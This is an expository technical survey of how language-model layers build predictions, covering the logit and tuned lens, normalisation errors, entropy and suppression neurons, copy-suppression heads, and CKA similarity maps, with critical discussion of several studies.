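The larger problem is that the tuned lens can't show where a hidden state turns from the current token to the next. It is trained only to match the model's final prediction, so it turns even a state that mainly describes the current token into a prediction of the next. It can hide other intermediate steps for the same reason. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) looks for intermediate values in sums that DeepSeek V3, a large open model, computes without writing out the steps. It uses the plain logit lens because a tuned lens would favour the final answer over the values leading up to it.

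Despite this preference, the tuned lens can still reveal information that later blocks override. When a prompt contains worked examples with wrong answers, the tuned lens gets better answers from intermediate states of BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models than the models' final answers.

### What an unreadable middle layer may hold

In the middle of Gemma 2, the lens returns tokens that look like noise, but this is weak evidence about how much the states contain. In the earlier example with a width of three, every token's row has a zero in the third place. If a middle block records "A comes next" by putting a large number in the third place of the state, so that $h = (0, 0, 5)$, all the logits are zero and the lens gives every token the same probability. If a later block then adds 5 to the first number whenever the third is large, A becomes by far the most likely token. The middle state already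 contained the answer, in a direction that has no effect on the logits. A tuned lens could find it by learning to copy the third number into the first place.

In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), the logit lens decoded 5% to 8% of tokens correctly in the middle layers, while one learned linear map decoded 30% to 36%. The logit lens revealed the computation that turns "best" into "worst" only at layers 9 to 11, while the tuned lens revealed it six layers earlier.

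Information can also stay in a form the output layer can't read, even at the last layer. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) examines Qwen3 on counting tasks. Linear probes at the positions of the counted items recovered the correct count almost perfectly ($R^2$ above 0.99), yet the model gave the wrong number. The title attributes the error to the direction in which the model stores the count. But the model produces its answer from the last position of the prompt, and the count may also not have fully reached that position. Training the same probe at the last position would help distinguish the two explanations.

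### Entropy and KL divergence by layer

Lad and colleagues applied the logit lens to one million tokens from the Pile in models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families. At each layer, they measured the entropy of the decoded distribution and its KL divergence from the final prediction.

In the first half of the stack, the KL divergence between the hidden state's prediction and the model's final prediction fell very little. It began to fall more steeply around the midpoint, where MLP neurons that raise the scores of specific tokens also become common. The fall was steeper and smoother in GPT-2 and Phi than in Pythia. In the last tenth of the stack, the divergence kept falling, sometimes faster than before.

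Lad and colleagues take this as evidence that the first half of the model builds features and the second half turns them into predictions. The tuned lens complicates that account, since its predictions improve fairly steadily in Pythia from the early layers on. Some of the change at the midpoint must therefore be a change of coordinates, in which information already useful for prediction moves into directions that the unembedding reads. It is hard to say how much, because the tuned lens's learned maps contribute some of the early improvement themselves.

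In some Pythia models, entropy rises over the final layers even as the divergence falls. This is possible because a decoded distribution can be more confident, as measured by entropy, than the model's final prediction. The last blocks then bring it closer to that prediction by spreading the probability out.

### Normalising exactly once

Curves like these are easy to distort near the end, where the real changes are large. The lens has to apply the final normalisation once, as the model does. Leaving it out scales the logits in proportion to the length of the state and drops the learned gains. States usually get longer with depth, so predictions from early states look too uncertain and those from late states too confident, and an entropy curve then partly reflects the length of the states.

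Doing it twice is a subtler mistake. The Hugging Face Transformers library, a common way to run open models, returns a list of hidden states, but for models such as GPT-2 and Llama it has already normalised the last one. Code that normalises every entry in the list then treats only the final layer differently. With RMSNorm, the second pass leaves the length alone but applies the gains again:

$$N(N(h))_i \propto g_i^2\,h_i.$$

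Consider two tokens with rows $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, gains of 1 and 1.2, and a final state $h = (4, 3)$.

| Normalisation | Logit of A | Logit of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.00 | 3.00 | 0.73 |
| once | 1.13 | 1.02 | 0.53 |
| twice | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.48 |

The model predicts A, but the doubly normalised state decodes to B. Such errors would produce a sudden dip at the end of a plot of accuracy by layer, as if the last block had undone part of the prediction.

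*Semantic Gravity Wells* checks for every prompt that the lens at the last layer reproduces the model's actual output exactly, as it must when the normalisation is applied once. A tuned lens needs the same check, because its learned map could partly compensate for a normalisation mistake and hide it.

### Concepts before words

The next token may also appear in another language before it appears in the right one. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 models prompts with one obvious continuation, such as the Chinese translation of the French "fleur". Llama 2 has single tokens for both the Chinese word "花" and the English "flower", so the logit lens shows the probability of each directly. They avoided the tuned lens, which would have learned to turn an English intermediate state into the Chinese answer.

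In Llama 2 70B, which has 80 blocks, they found three phases:

| Blocks completed | Entropy | Token energy | Dominant language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to 30% | Chinese |

A uniform distribution over 32,000 tokens has an entropy of about 15 bits, so the lens gives almost no information in the first 40 layers. Unlike in Gemma 2 2B, it doesn't even return the current token. Llama 2 has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so a hidden state can stay close to the current token's embedding without pointing towards that token's row in the unembedding matrix.

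Token energy measures how much of a state bears on the immediate prediction. Squared, it is

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{mean}_w\,\cos^2(h, u_w)}{\text{mean}_{v,w}\,\cos^2(u_v, u_w)},$$

where $u_w$ is the unembedding row for token $w$. A state that is as well aligned with the rows as they are with one another scores 100%. When "flower" already leads by a wide margin, the score is still only about 20%, so most of the state lies in directions that hardly affect the logits.

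Wendler and colleagues propose that Llama 2 works in three stages, and they don't conclude that it translates into English and back. In their account, the early layers work in an "input space", where they combine tokens into words and larger units. The middle layers work in a "concept space", which represents the idea of a flower along with other information, such as the language to answer in. The last layers move into an "output space" and choose the word. English words score higher in the middle layers because almost 90% of the training text was English, which left the concept closer to the row for "flower" than to the row for "花".

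The results only partly support this reading. A state that represents the English word and stores the target language elsewhere would also have low token energy. When Llama 2 only had to repeat a word, the Chinese token's probability rose alongside the English one's, but in German, French and Russian, the English token still rose first. Wendler and colleagues suspect tokenization is the reason, because all the Chinese words had their own tokens, compared with 13% of the Russian ones.

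The depth of the turn also depends heavily on what counts as the next token, as the three phases show. Llama 2 70B has a word with the right meaning soon after the midpoint, but the right word in the right language becomes the top prediction only in the last eighth of the layers. The test that Lys and colleagues used on Gemma 2 counts only the exact next token, so it would miss the stage at which a model has the right meaning but doesn't yet predict the exact word.

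Something similar seems to happen with writing systems. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) uses the logit lens to study how models choose a script and finds fragments of romanised words in the last ten layers. It leaves out the earlier layers, where the lens is poorly calibrated. It takes the fragments to show what can be decoded, not that the model needs them to produce its answer.

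## What do the last few blocks change in the prediction?

The logit lens shows that a prediction keeps changing until the last block, but not which components change it. Examining the MLP neurons one at a time can help identify them. Multiplying the vector $w$ that a neuron adds to the stream by the unembedding matrix gives the neuron's direct effect on every logit, before the final normalisation rescales everything. This calculation doesn't require running the model on any text.

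### Neurons that raise or lower a set of tokens

Some neurons in the upper half of a model affect the prediction in ways that are easy to interpret. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found one neuron in GPT-2 medium that raises the logits of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years, and another that lowers the logits of tokens containing an opening bracket. They call a neuron that raises the logits of a coherent set of tokens a prediction neuron, and one that lowers them a suppression neuron.

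To find these neurons automatically, they take the cosine $c_t$ between $w$ and the row of every token $t$ and look at the shape of the distribution. With $\mu$ the mean of the cosines and $\sigma$ their standard deviation,

$$\text{kurtosis} = \text{mean}_t\left(\frac{c_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4, \qquad \text{skew} = \text{mean}_t\left(\frac{c_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3.$$

High kurtosis means that a few tokens lie far from all the others, and the sign of the skew shows on which side. For example, suppose a neuron raises 10 tokens out of 1,000 by the same amount and leaves the rest alone. Its kurtosis is 98 and its skew 9.8, compared with 3 and 0 for a normal distribution. If it lowers the 10 tokens instead, the kurtosis is the same and the skew is −9.8. (A neuron that raises half the vocabulary and lowers the other half has a kurtosis of only 1. Gurnee and colleagues find these "partition neurons"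 by their high variance. One of them separates tokens that begin with a space from tokens that don't.)

Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to five versions of GPT-2 medium that differ only in their random starting values. In all five, prediction neurons become more common from about the middle layer onward, then the balance shifts suddenly towards suppression neurons near the end. Tied embeddings could conceivably produce this pattern, so the researchers repeated the analysis on five untied Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They got largely the same result.

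The suppression neurons activate at unexpected times. For example, one that lowers the logits of years is far more active when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it activates when a year is plausible but not certain, and that the model combines many such neurons, some raising the logits of years and some lowering them, to get a better estimate than any one neuron could give. This pattern is consistent with their explanation, but also with the neuron just correcting for prediction neurons that tend to raise those logits too much.

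### Do the counts explain the change?

Lad and colleagues counted both types of neuron in 16 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families. Prediction neurons appear around the midpoint and are most common about 85% of the way through the model, or around block 27 of 32. They then become less common, and suppression neurons outnumber them in the last few blocks. The MLP outputs also get longer towards the end. From these patterns and a general fall in entropy, they infer a final stage they call residual sharpening, in which the last blocks narrow the output distribution by removing leftover features that add noise.

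The counts are weaker evidence for this than they look, because lowering a logit can sharpen or flatten a distribution, depending on the token. In the earlier example, tokens A, B and C had probabilities of 0.39, 0.56 and 0.05, with an entropy of 0.84. Lowering C's logit by 1 reduces the entropy to 0.76. Lowering B's logit by 1 raises it slightly, to 0.86, and makes A the most likely token. If suppression neurons mostly activate when their tokens are plausible, many of them may have an effect closer to that of lowering B's logit. In some Pythia models, entropy rises over the final layers.

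The density of these neurons doesn't explain how quickly different model families settle on a prediction, either. Lad and colleagues report that in the best Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons in each layer are prediction neurons and 25% are suppression neurons. These densities are 5 to 8 times those in GPT-2 and 3 to 7 times those in Pythia, and they link them to Phi's steep fall in KL divergence. But the fall is also steeper and smoother in GPT-2 than in Pythia, although GPT-2 seems to have no more of these neurons, and probably fewer.

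The labels are doubtful for Llama and Qwen. GPT-2's activation function hardly goes below zero, so a neuron that promotes years when active can't do much to suppress them. Llama and Qwen instead use a gated MLP, which multiplies each neuron's activation by a second learned projection of the input. The product can be strongly negative, which reverses the effect of $w$ on every token. The same neuron could therefore promote years in one text and suppress them in another, and the output weights alone would not show which it usually does.

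The growing length of the MLP outputs is also ambiguous, because a long vector can have almost no direct effect on any logit. Some of the neurons with the largest weights in the last block of GPT-2 add such vectors.

### The "-ing" probe

Lad and colleagues tested whether the neurons work as an ensemble by measuring how well the neurons' activations predict that the next token will end in "ing". They picked 32 prediction and suppression neurons with strong effects on such tokens, including neurons from GPT-2 XL, and trained linear probes on the neurons' activations at the preceding position. Half of the test examples continued with an "-ing" token. The best single-neuron probes used suppression neurons and were about as accurate as the model's top prediction. Probes on groups of prediction neurons did better than any single-neuron probe and sometimes better than the model.

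The strong results for suppression neurons support the earlier observation that these neurons are active when their tokens are likely. The comparison with the model is less informative because the probe's task is easier. If the model gives "the" a probability of 0.4 and "running", "walking" and "sitting" 0.2 each, its top token is "the". It is then counted as not predicting "-ing", even though it gives "-ing" words a total probability of 0.6. The probe is also trained on data in which half the continuations end in "ing", far more than in ordinary text. A fairer comparison would add up the model's probabilities for all "-ing" tokens and choose the best threshold on the same data.

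Combining neurons improves almost any probe, so the gain from groups is not much evidence of an ensemble either. A group of random neurons from the same layers would have been a useful control. Testing whether the model itself combines these neurons to predict an "-ing" word would require ablating them, first singly and then together.

### Running late blocks twice

In their most direct test of sharpening, Lad and colleagues ran each of five neighbouring blocks twice before moving on to the next. Repeating blocks in the second half of the stack consistently lowered the entropy of the final prediction compared with the intact model. Repeating earlier blocks did not lower it as much.

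Repeating blocks changes the computation, so it is better evidence than the neuron counts. It shows that running the later blocks again makes a model more confident. But the repeated stretches include the region where prediction neurons are most common as well as the last few blocks, so the lower entropy may come from promoting likely tokens more strongly instead of clearing away leftovers. Repeating the blocks while holding the suppression neurons at their normal activations would distinguish these explanations. A second pass also gives a block an input that already contains its own output, which never happens in training, so its effect may differ from that of the first pass.

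Lad and colleagues report that repeating blocks at 80% to 90% of the depth also improved benchmark scores. They show this for Qwen 2.5 on HellaSwag, a test where the model picks the best ending for a short passage, and attribute the gain to a clearer prediction. This explanation could be right even if the ranking of tokens never changed, because the usual way to score HellaSwag is to add up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each ending. Sharpening every distribution can change which ending has the highest total.

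### How can a neuron change only the confidence?

The last blocks can use the final normalisation to make the model less confident without favouring any token. In the example with three tokens, no row of the unembedding used the third dimension. Adding 12 in that dimension changes $h$ from $(3, 4, 0)$ to $(3, 4, 12)$ and increases its length from 5 to 13. After normalisation, the first two numbers are therefore 5/13 of what they would have been without the addition, and every logit shrinks by the same factor.

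| | $h = (3, 4, 0)$ | $h = (3, 4, 12)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Logits of A, B, C | 1.04, 1.39, −1.04 | 0.40, 0.53, −0.40 |
| Probability of A | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Probability of B | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Probability of C | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Entropy | 0.84 | 1.03 |

The order of the tokens is the same, but the distribution is flatter. In general, if $v$ is the part of $h$ that affects the logits and $n$ is a perpendicular part that doesn't, adding $n$ divides all the logits by

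$$T = \sqrt{1 + \frac{\lVert n\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2}},$$

which is 2.6 here. This has the same effect as raising the temperature, a setting that people use to make a chatbot's output more varied.

Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the last block of GPT-2 medium that seems to control the entropy of the prediction. Its weights are the 15th largest in the model, yet its effect on the logits varies less across tokens than that of any other neuron. Weight decay penalises large weights, so the neuron probably does something useful. When they set its activation to increasingly high values, the scale that the final normalisation divides by and the entropy both rose sharply, while the rank of the correct next token hardly changed. They called it an entropy neuron. A neuron one block earlier, which writes in nearly the opposite direction (a cosine of −0.89), lowered the entropy.

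They also noticed cases in which raising the entropy neuron's activation made the model more confident, and concluded that the true mechanism might be more complicated. A simple explanation may be that the stream already has a component in the hidden direction, which the formula assumes is zero. If $h$ is $(3, 4, -12)$, adding 12 to the third coordinate cancels that component and restores the sharper distribution. Whether a neuron flattens or sharpens the distribution therefore depends on what earlier blocks have written in that direction, which would also explain why two neurons that write in opposite directions have opposite effects.

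### How much of the effect goes through the normalisation?

Fixing a neuron at chosen values shows what it can do, but not what it does on ordinary text. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, started from normal runs instead. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the total change in the loss. Then they made the same replacement but kept the scale of the final normalisation at its original value. What remains is the direct effect, so the share that goes through the normalisation is

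$$1 - \frac{\text{direct effect}}{\text{total effect}}.$$

For 100 random neurons in the last block of GPT-2 small, the direct and total effects were about the same. For six entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect, and in some cases only a small fraction of it.

These neurons need directions that barely affect the logits through the unembedding, and GPT-2 small has some. Stolfo and colleagues decomposed its unembedding matrix into 768 perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly each affects the logits. The effect drops to almost nothing around the 755th, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to the directions after that. It is surprising that the model has these spare directions, because its output layer is already short of dimensions. Either adjusting confidence helps the model enough to justify reserving about a dozen dimensions, or something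 else in training leaves them free.

Dropout may be one cause of the nearly unused directions. This training method randomly sets some of the numbers in the stream to zero, which encourages a model to store information redundantly. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in dropout, and the version trained with it had a more pronounced set of these directions. The entropy neurons could therefore be using a by-product of training.

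Normalisation accounted for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. In Pythia and Gemma, these neurons therefore affect the loss mostly by changing logits directly, and the account based on unused directions is incomplete. That account works well in Llama 2 7B. When Stolfo and colleagues ablated the last block's neurons one at a time on 4,000 tokens, the entropy neurons stood out because ablating them changed the entropy but rarely the top token.

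The normalisation can also make a model more confident. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained models with two blocks and 4,051 parameters on groups of three symbols in random order. One symbol stands for a cause and the other two for its effects, each of which matches the cause with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.8, one effect makes the matching cause 80% likely, and two effects that agree make it 94% likely. To predict correctly, the model has to double the log-odds after a second effect that agrees with the first.

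After the attention step, the part of the vector that points to the cause was about the same after one effect as after two. But the whole vector was shorter after two, mainly because the part that distinguishes the three kinds of symbol had shrunk. The final normalisation therefore divided by a smaller number, which caused most of the increase in confidence. On combinations withheld from training, the vector shrank only 67% as much and the models were underconfident. Mohammadpour and Franke caution that these results do not transfer directly to large models. The results do show that training can produce fairly accurate confidence through the length of the vector alone.

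### Hedging on repeated text

Stolfo and colleagues describe the strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 small, number 2378 in the last block, as a hedge. In one passage, the model wrongly assigns a high probability to "otherapy" after "Mes". The neuron activates, and the loss rises less than it otherwise would. To measure the effect over many tokens, they capped the neuron's activation at its average. Without the cap, the loss is slightly higher where the model is right and much lower where it is confidently wrong.

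Any flattening of the distribution would produce that pattern, even at random positions. A useful hedge has to be stronger where the model tends to be too confident. Repeated text provides some evidence of this. Stolfo and colleagues took 100 tokens of web text and gave them to the model twice in a row. The second time, the model can predict most tokens by copying, and its loss and entropy fall sharply. Neuron 2378 becomes much more active at the same time. Holding it at its average level from the first pass lowered the entropy of the second pass by up to 70%. In natural text with a repeated run of six tokens, the reduction was up to 20%. (Both are percentages of an entropy that is already low, so the change in the probabilities may be modest.)

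They then traced part of the signal to induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. When they forced one induction head in block 5 to attend only to the first token of the text, the neuron's average activation fell from about 9 to about 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average over repeated text, the activation stayed at about 8. That average carries no information about which token comes next, so the neuron seems to respond to the repetition itself. The induction head is only part of the circuit, because adding the same average during the first pass did little to activate the neuron.

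### Pulling towards common tokens

A model that knows nothing about the context does best to predict each token in proportion to its overall frequency. Stolfo and colleagues found that Pythia 410M moves towards this distribution as its entropy rises, and looked for neurons that contribute to the shift. If $f_t$ is the frequency of token $t$ in the training text, the direction to look for in the logits is

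$$v_t = \ln f_t - \text{mean}_s \ln f_s.$$

Adding $\beta v$ to the logits multiplies each token's probability by $f_t^{\,\beta}$, and softmax then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, if one token is ten times as common as another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 1.26.

Each neuron in the last block was ablated twice, once normally and once with the logits' component along the token-frequency direction $v$ held constant. For a few neurons, called token-frequency neurons, the effect was much smaller in the second version. Unlike entropy neurons, they change the logits directly and can change the order of the tokens. The same test found token-frequency neurons in GPT-2 small and Pythia 1B, with about 60% of their effect going through $v$. Because GPT-2's training text is not public, its token frequencies were estimated from a sample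 of OpenWebText.

Stolfo and colleagues look most closely at neuron 417 in Pythia 410M. When it is more active, the prediction moves closer to the token frequency distribution, even though the neuron's weights lower common tokens and raise rare ones. They conclude that the model overpredicts common tokens on average, but there is another possible explanation. They measure the KL divergence of the model's prediction from the frequency distribution, which heavily penalises a prediction that gives a token far less than its usual share. When the model is confident, it gives most rare tokens almost no probability, so raising them could reduce the divergence whether or not the model overpredicts common ones.

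On repeated text, the same neuron has the opposite effect on confidence. It becomes more active there, and returning it to its average level raises the entropy. This would make sense if the token to be copied is often rarer than its competitors, since lowering the probability of common tokens would then raise that of the copied token. Neuron 417 shifts probability from common tokens to rare ones, and the effect on the model's confidence depends on which token is most likely, so it would be misleading to call it a confidence neuron.

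### A late head that works against copying

Some attention heads also lower the scores of specific tokens. For example, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the copy-suppression head in the second-last block of GPT-2 small lowers the score of "Adobe", which the model was likely to repeat. This raises the probability of the correct continuation, "passwords".

McDougall and colleagues wanted to know how much of the head's behaviour this explains. They took the head's direct effect on the logits and removed everything except copy suppression. For each earlier token the head attends to, they kept only the part of its output that lowers that same token. They also kept this only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the logit lens rated most likely to come next, and replaced the rest with averages. They then compared the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions with the divergence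 when they replaced the head's whole direct output with its average:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\bar D_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{\bar D_{\text{average output}}} = 76.9\%.$$

The figure was 88.1% for the 1% of tokens where removing the head changed the prediction most. This is a very complete account of what one component does on general text, but it doesn't explain how strongly the head will act in a given context.

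The head also seems to improve calibration. It raises the entropy of the prediction and reduces the model's overconfidence, while most attention heads in GPT-2 small do the opposite. McDougall and colleagues also write that removing the head's direct effect makes the model underconfident, which contradicts this and is probably a slip. They don't conclude that the head exists to improve calibration. Words already in a text are likely to appear again, so earlier components may learn to copy them too readily, and a head that learned only to correct this would improve calibration as a side effect. Pythia has weaker versions of such heads without tied embeddings, so McDougall and colleagues' third suggestion, that the heads counteract the tendency of tied embeddings to repeat the current token, can't be the full explanation.

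Copy suppression can also hide the effect of other interventions. When GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right name, copy-suppression heads partly counteract the name movers. Ablating the name movers leaves less to suppress, so the suppression weakens. This weakening accounted for 39% of the compensation that McDougall and colleagues measured in later heads. Removing a component from an earlier block can therefore underestimate its importance, because the last blocks compensate for part of the loss.

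### Do the last blocks still choose the token?

The last blocks can change the top token as well as calibrate the prediction. Entropy neurons mostly leave the top token the same, and in the name task copy suppression lowers the correct name's score but leaves it on top. But the head that lowers the score of "love" after "All's fair in love and" is useful mainly because another word can then become the top token.

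Judging by the logit lens, models also seem to make some specific choices late in the stack. Examples are Llama 2 70B's switch from an English word to the Chinese one and GPT-2's late prediction of the second "plasma". Even if such a choice exists earlier in a form the lens doesn't detect, the late blocks have to convert it into logits, and an error there would produce the wrong word.

Another kind of specific work is choosing between two forms of a word, such as "has" and "have" after a singular subject. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) measures how much each component adds to the difference between the two words' logits, and finds that MLPs learn features that favour grammatically acceptable words. This measure would miss an entropy neuron almost completely, because such a neuron adds almost nothing to any difference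 between logits until the normalisation rescales them. Stolfo and colleagues criticise the standard methods in general for this. Even in the same block, a study will tend to find specific choices if it traces contributions to particular words, and calibration if it measures entropy.

Lad and colleagues allow for such a mixture, noting that several stages may take place within one layer and that individual tokens may follow different paths from the average. One could measure the size of each part by ablating all the entropy neurons in the last few blocks together, then all the prediction and suppression neurons, and counting how often the top token changes in each case. Ablating single neurons, as in the experiment on Llama 2 7B, is likely to understate how often prediction and suppression neurons change the top token if many of them contribute to the same effect.

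The neurons and heads in these experiments also come from base models, trained only to predict text, with at most about 7 billion parameters. Instruction tuning could change how confident a model should be and which words it should avoid. Lad and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning mostly changed the weights of the middle layers, so many of the late neurons may still have the same effect on the vocabulary after tuning. But they could activate at different times, because their inputs would have changed. Comparing the output weights of a model's base and instruction-tuned versions would be an easy first check, but finding out when the neurons activate would require running both versions on the same conversations.

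## What do similarity measures across layers show?

The logit lens and the neuron counts both depend on the unembedding matrix, so they miss whatever a hidden state holds in directions that don't affect the logits. One can also compare two layers' hidden states directly, without using that matrix. If the blocks at the two ends do special work, the states should change a lot at both ends and less in between. Lad and colleagues compared layers this way in several models and took the result as evidence that models work in stages. The strength of that evidence depends on what the measures respond to and on how similar the layers would be in a model without stages.

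### Cosine similarity, angular distance and CKA

Suppose we run $n$ texts through a model and take one hidden state per text from each of two layers, $x_i$ from the first and $y_i$ from the second. Cosine similarity compares the directions of the two states for the same text:

$$\cos(x_i, y_i) = \frac{x_i \cdot y_i}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert y_i\rVert}.$$

It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones, and researchers usually average it over the texts. Angular distance expresses the same information as an angle,

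$$d(x_i, y_i) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\big(\cos(x_i, y_i)\big),$$

which runs from 0 for the same direction to 1 for opposite directions. It helps with neighbouring layers, whose cosines are often close to 1. Cosines of 0.99 and 0.999 look almost the same, but the angles are 8.1 and 2.6 degrees.

CKA, or centered kernel alignment, compares how two layers arrange the whole set of texts. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing neural networks. To compute the linear version, put the states of each layer into the rows of a matrix, $X$ or $Y$, and subtract the mean of each column. Then

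$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The same number comes out if we list the dot products between every pair of texts in one layer, do the same for the other layer, and take the cosine between the two lists. CKA is therefore high when texts that lie close together in one layer also lie close together in the other, wherever in the space that is.

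The measures ignore different changes:

| Change to all the states of one layer | Cosine and angular distance | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| multiply them by one positive number | same | same |
| multiply each by its own positive number | same | changes |
| rotate them together | changes | same |
| add the same vector to each | changes | same |

CKA does respond if one stretches some directions more than others. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this, because they proved that a measure that ignores every invertible linear map can't tell any two layers apart once there are at least as many dimensions as inputs. In a test on ten image networks that differed only in their random starting values, linear CKA matched each layer with its counterpart in another network 99.3% of the time. Two versions of canonical correlation analysis, an older measure that does ignore such maps, managed 1.4% and 10.6%.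 (On transformers, the older measures did reasonably well too.)

Ignoring rotation makes sense when comparing two models, because nothing makes two training runs use the same directions. Researchers can then find which layer of one model most resembles a given layer of the other. Within one model, ignoring rotation can hide a real difference, because later blocks read fixed directions. If block 10 rotated every state by 90 degrees, CKA would not change, but later blocks would receive input they could not use.

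### An example with four points

Take four inputs and two dimensions:

| Input | $X$ | $X$ rotated by 90° | $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |

Every cosine between $X$ and its rotated copy is 0, and every angular distance is 0.5. Their CKA is 1, because rotation leaves the dot products between inputs unchanged. $Z$ puts inputs 1 and 2 in the same place, whereas $X$ puts them on opposite sides. The CKA between $X$ and $Z$ is 0.

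Adding (10, 10) to every point of $X$ and of $Z$ raises all four cosines between them above 0.99, because the points then lie in almost the same direction from the origin. The CKA is still 0, since subtracting the column means removes the offset. Without that subtraction, the same formula gives 0.995.

Language models have offsets like this. In 2019, Kawin Ethayarajh reported that in the upper layers of GPT-2, even the vectors of unrelated words point in nearly the same direction. This makes a cosine of 0.95 between two layers hard to interpret, because two unrelated states might score nearly as high. The usual remedy is to subtract each layer's average state first. Jiang, Zhou and Zhu did this in *Tracing Representation Progression* (2024) and found that, in a small image transformer, the average cosine between each layer and the last followed the same course as CKA. Rotating one layer's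 states would change the cosine but not CKA, so they concluded that the layers differ little by rotation, and they attributed this to the residual connections.

### Maps with blocks

Lad and colleagues computed CKA for every pair of layers in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B, and found groups of neighbouring layers that resemble one another more than they resemble the rest. When the results are coloured on a square grid, they look more block-like than those of a model whose states change steadily, which would give a bright diagonal that fades towards the corners. They used the state at the last token of texts from the Pile, up to 512 tokens long, in batches of 128, and an estimator of CKA that corrects for sampling bias. Other models they tested gave similar maps.

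They conclude that the blocks reflect the robustness they found when they deleted or reordered layers, and that neighbouring layers share a kind of computation that takes place in stages. Their full account has four stages: detokenization, building features, combining many neurons into a prediction, and residual sharpening. The maps support only the idea that there are stages, and the evidence for what each stage does comes from elsewhere, such as attention patterns and neuron counts.

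*Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (Phang, Liu and Bowman, 2021) had earlier reported blocks in a study of three encoders, models that read a whole text at once and don't predict the next token. Before fine-tuning, layers of ALBERT became gradually less similar the farther apart they were. After fine-tuning on a task such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, the first 10 or so of its 24 layers formed one cluster and the rest another. RoBERTa showed the same pattern on nearly all of twelve tasks, but ELECTRA mostly didn't.

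More recent work reads a lot into such maps. *CAST* (2025) finds three groups of layers and takes the boundaries between them as confirmation that the groups perform fundamentally different operations. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) turns boundaries into a number. If $M_l$ is the row of the map for layer $l$, the score for the step to the next layer is

$$\delta_l = \lVert M_{l+1} - M_l\rVert,$$

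and large peaks count as boundaries between compartments.

ALBERT is a problem for the claim about different operations, because it uses the same weights in every layer. Its two clusters must come from one block applied over and over. (The same weights can have different effects on different inputs, so the two halves may still do different work. But the boundary doesn't show that the layers on either side have learned different things.)

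Layers within a cluster need not do similar work either. CKA compares hidden states, which are running totals of what the layers add, and two totals can be nearly equal even if the latest additions have nothing in common. Lad and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that neighbouring layers add. In the later part of both GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B, the vectors from neighbouring MLPs are close to perpendicular. The vectors from neighbouring attention layers become more alike in the second half of GPT-2 XL but close to perpendicular in Pythia 1.4B.

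So a block of similar layers could be doing little, or it could be doing a lot in small steps. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) finds both interpretations in the literature on image models. Some researchers consider highly similar layers redundant, while others think they gradually build up features for later use.

### How similar would unrelated blocks look?

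The residual connection makes neighbouring layers similar whatever the blocks do. If a block adds a vector perpendicular to the state and $r$ times as long, the cosine between the states before and after is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2}},$$

which is 0.96 for $r = 0.3$ and still 0.71 for $r = 1$.

This can be extended to a whole model. Imagine 32 blocks that have nothing to do with one another. Each adds a vector as long as the embedding and perpendicular to everything already in the stream. After $k$ blocks the state is the sum of $k+1$ perpendicular vectors, so the cosine between the states after $k$ and $l$ blocks, with $k \le l$, is

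$$\sqrt{\frac{k+1}{l+1}}.$$

Linear CKA gives the same values if the blocks' outputs vary independently from text to text, with equal spread, and each block writes to its own set of directions. The similarity is 0.71 across the first block and 0.98 across the last. On a map of these similarities, the early layers seem to transform the state and the late layers seem to barely change it, although every block adds the same amount.

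The boundary score from *Surfing the Activation Wave* would be about 0.78 across the first block of this imaginary model and 0.06 across the last. We should therefore expect a peak at the bottom of a real model even if it has no stages. A peak near the top is more interesting, because nothing in the imaginary model would produce one. The imaginary model's map also has no blocks with clear edges, so the residual connection alone doesn't explain the ones in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B.

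However, real blocks don't all add vectors of the same length. In the models that Lad and colleagues studied, the MLP outputs get longer towards the last layers, which lowers the similarity between neighbouring layers there. This growth alone could produce an edge near the last layers. It would be fairer to compare the real map with a baseline that uses each block's actual output length but a random direction, and see where they differ.

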